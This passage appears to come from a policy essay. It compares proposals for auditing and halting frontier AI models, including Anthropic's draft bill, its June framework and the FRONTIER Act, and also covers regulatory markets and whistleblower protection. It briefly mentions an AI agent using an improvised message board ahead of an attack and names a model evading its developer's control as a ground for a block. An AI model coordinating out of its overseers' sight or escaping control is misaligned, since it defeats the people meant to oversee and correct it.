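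Outsiders can't explain what is wrong with a decision if the company controls all the evidence. OpenAI, for example, chose which dates METR could examine after the Hugging Face attack. Cohen and Suzor recommend publishing audit reports, changing auditors regularly and forbidding auditors to sell other services to the same client. They also want a public system for reporting incidents, and something like freedom-of-information requests for AI companies. Some information would have to stay secret, such as a weakness that hackers could exploit, but the company should not decide alone what to withhold.

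These proposals come from democratic theory and experience in other fields, and Cohen and Suzor call for experiments to test them. Giving more people a right to object usually slows decisions. That is acceptable for a product launch, but delaying an urgent safety fix could be dangerous.

### Protecting people who disagree from within

Employees often see a mistake before outsiders can, but they depend on the company for their jobs. An OpenAI team, for example, noticed an agent using an improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Cohen and Suzor list several internal or advisory groups that did not last. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner, and Google closed an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Most of these groups had no legal protection, so Cohen and Suzor suggest creating some posts by law, letting shareholders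 or independent committees fill them, and protecting the holders from arbitrary dismissal.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the law require developers to provide anonymous channels for reporting concerns. The law would also ban retaliation and any contract that stops employees from going to the authorities. Nobody appoints a whistleblower to check the company, and she may see far more than an outside evaluator. But she can't force the company to change anything, so protecting her is useful only if the official who receives her report can demand the records and act on them.

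### Letting regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed making regulators compete with one another. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes the scheme. A government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, and AI companies must buy regulation from one of them. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that a private regulator's power to impose fines and requirements would come partly from its contract with the company and partly from the government.

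Competition among regulators is attractive because one that invented a quicker or cheaper way to test models could win customers. The danger is that competition could also encourage leniency, as it did among New York's emissions-testing garages. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators should not compete on how well they meet the public goals. The government would supervise the results and could take away a regulator's licence.

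Whether that works depends on how likely the government is to catch a lenient regulator. If leniency brings in an extra $2 million a year and the licence is worth $20 million, the government needs at least a one in ten chance of catching the regulator each year. That may be feasible when officials can measure the result again, as they can with car exhaust. But if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, a careful regulator and a careless one will have the same perfect record until it does. The government would have to judge their methods and near misses instead, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to get from the private sector.

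A market for private regulators may also have too few customers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market and argues for rewarding vigilance, asks whether the rules should cover many AI companies or only a few. If only five developers need a regulator, each could threaten to take away a fifth of the market. Unlike most evaluators, a private regulator in this scheme can force a company to make changes, but that company chooses and pays the regulator.

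### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The draft would enact much of the company's June framework. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, had been before the House since July, and *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets out its terms. The three proposals differ on the main questions about evaluators.

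| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Qualified evaluators, perhaps with a licence | Organisations with a government licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer, with random assignment and pooled funding as options | The developer hires the evaluator | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
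| What they can see | Unredacted reports and the most capable models | Unredacted material and records at any time | Information from the developer on a continuing basis |
| Who can stop a model | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

None of them lets the evaluator stop a model. Nor does the framework OpenAI published in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act and the draft bill, evaluators who find an imminent catastrophic risk must instead tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

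Critics objected most to the choice of evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. But thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that it gives auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act does.

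Licensing would keep out unqualified evaluators, but it would not remove a licensed evaluator's reason to please the developer that hires it. The FRONTIER Act leaves that problem largely unsolved, although it requires an annual report to Congress on evaluators' independence. Anthropic's June framework went further, suggesting that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random. Random assignment was part of what made audits more honest in the Gujarat experiment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said after the leak that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces his statement.

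### How hard should it be to stop a model?

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that these limits leave out smaller disasters and other harms, such as AI-powered fraud.

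Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. A judge could act before anyone died, because the rule concerns risk. But the Commerce Department would have to show that an unprecedented disaster was imminent, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The draft also requires the judge to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy campaign group, complained that the draft omits the harm of leaving the model running. He also argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk.

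Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The draft lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which even thezvi considered a big improvement on earlier rules.

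Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse of the emergency power. CNA reports that the government had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the power if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly. A government that can shut down a developer at will can also punish it for criticism, and other companies would learn to keep quiet.

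The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model before a hearing. The provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A mistaken order would lose the company some sales and time, but nobody could undo a catastrophe caused by a model that a judge had mistakenly refused to stop. This difference favours stopping the model before the hearing, provided the hearing follows soon.

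Anthropic's June framework contains a compromise that might address both fears. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework also suggests letting the agency act only on specific grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and requiring it to treat all developers alike. A president then couldn't stop a model merely because he disliked the company, unless he also controlled the evaluators.

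Letting states act as well involves a similar trade-off. Suppose federal officials would miss 30% of dangerous models, and a state court working independently would miss 50%. Together they would miss 15%. But if each wrongly blocked 5% of safe models, nearly 10% of safe models would be blocked by one or the other. A second authority therefore makes more sense if developers can get a mistaken block overturned within weeks rather than years.
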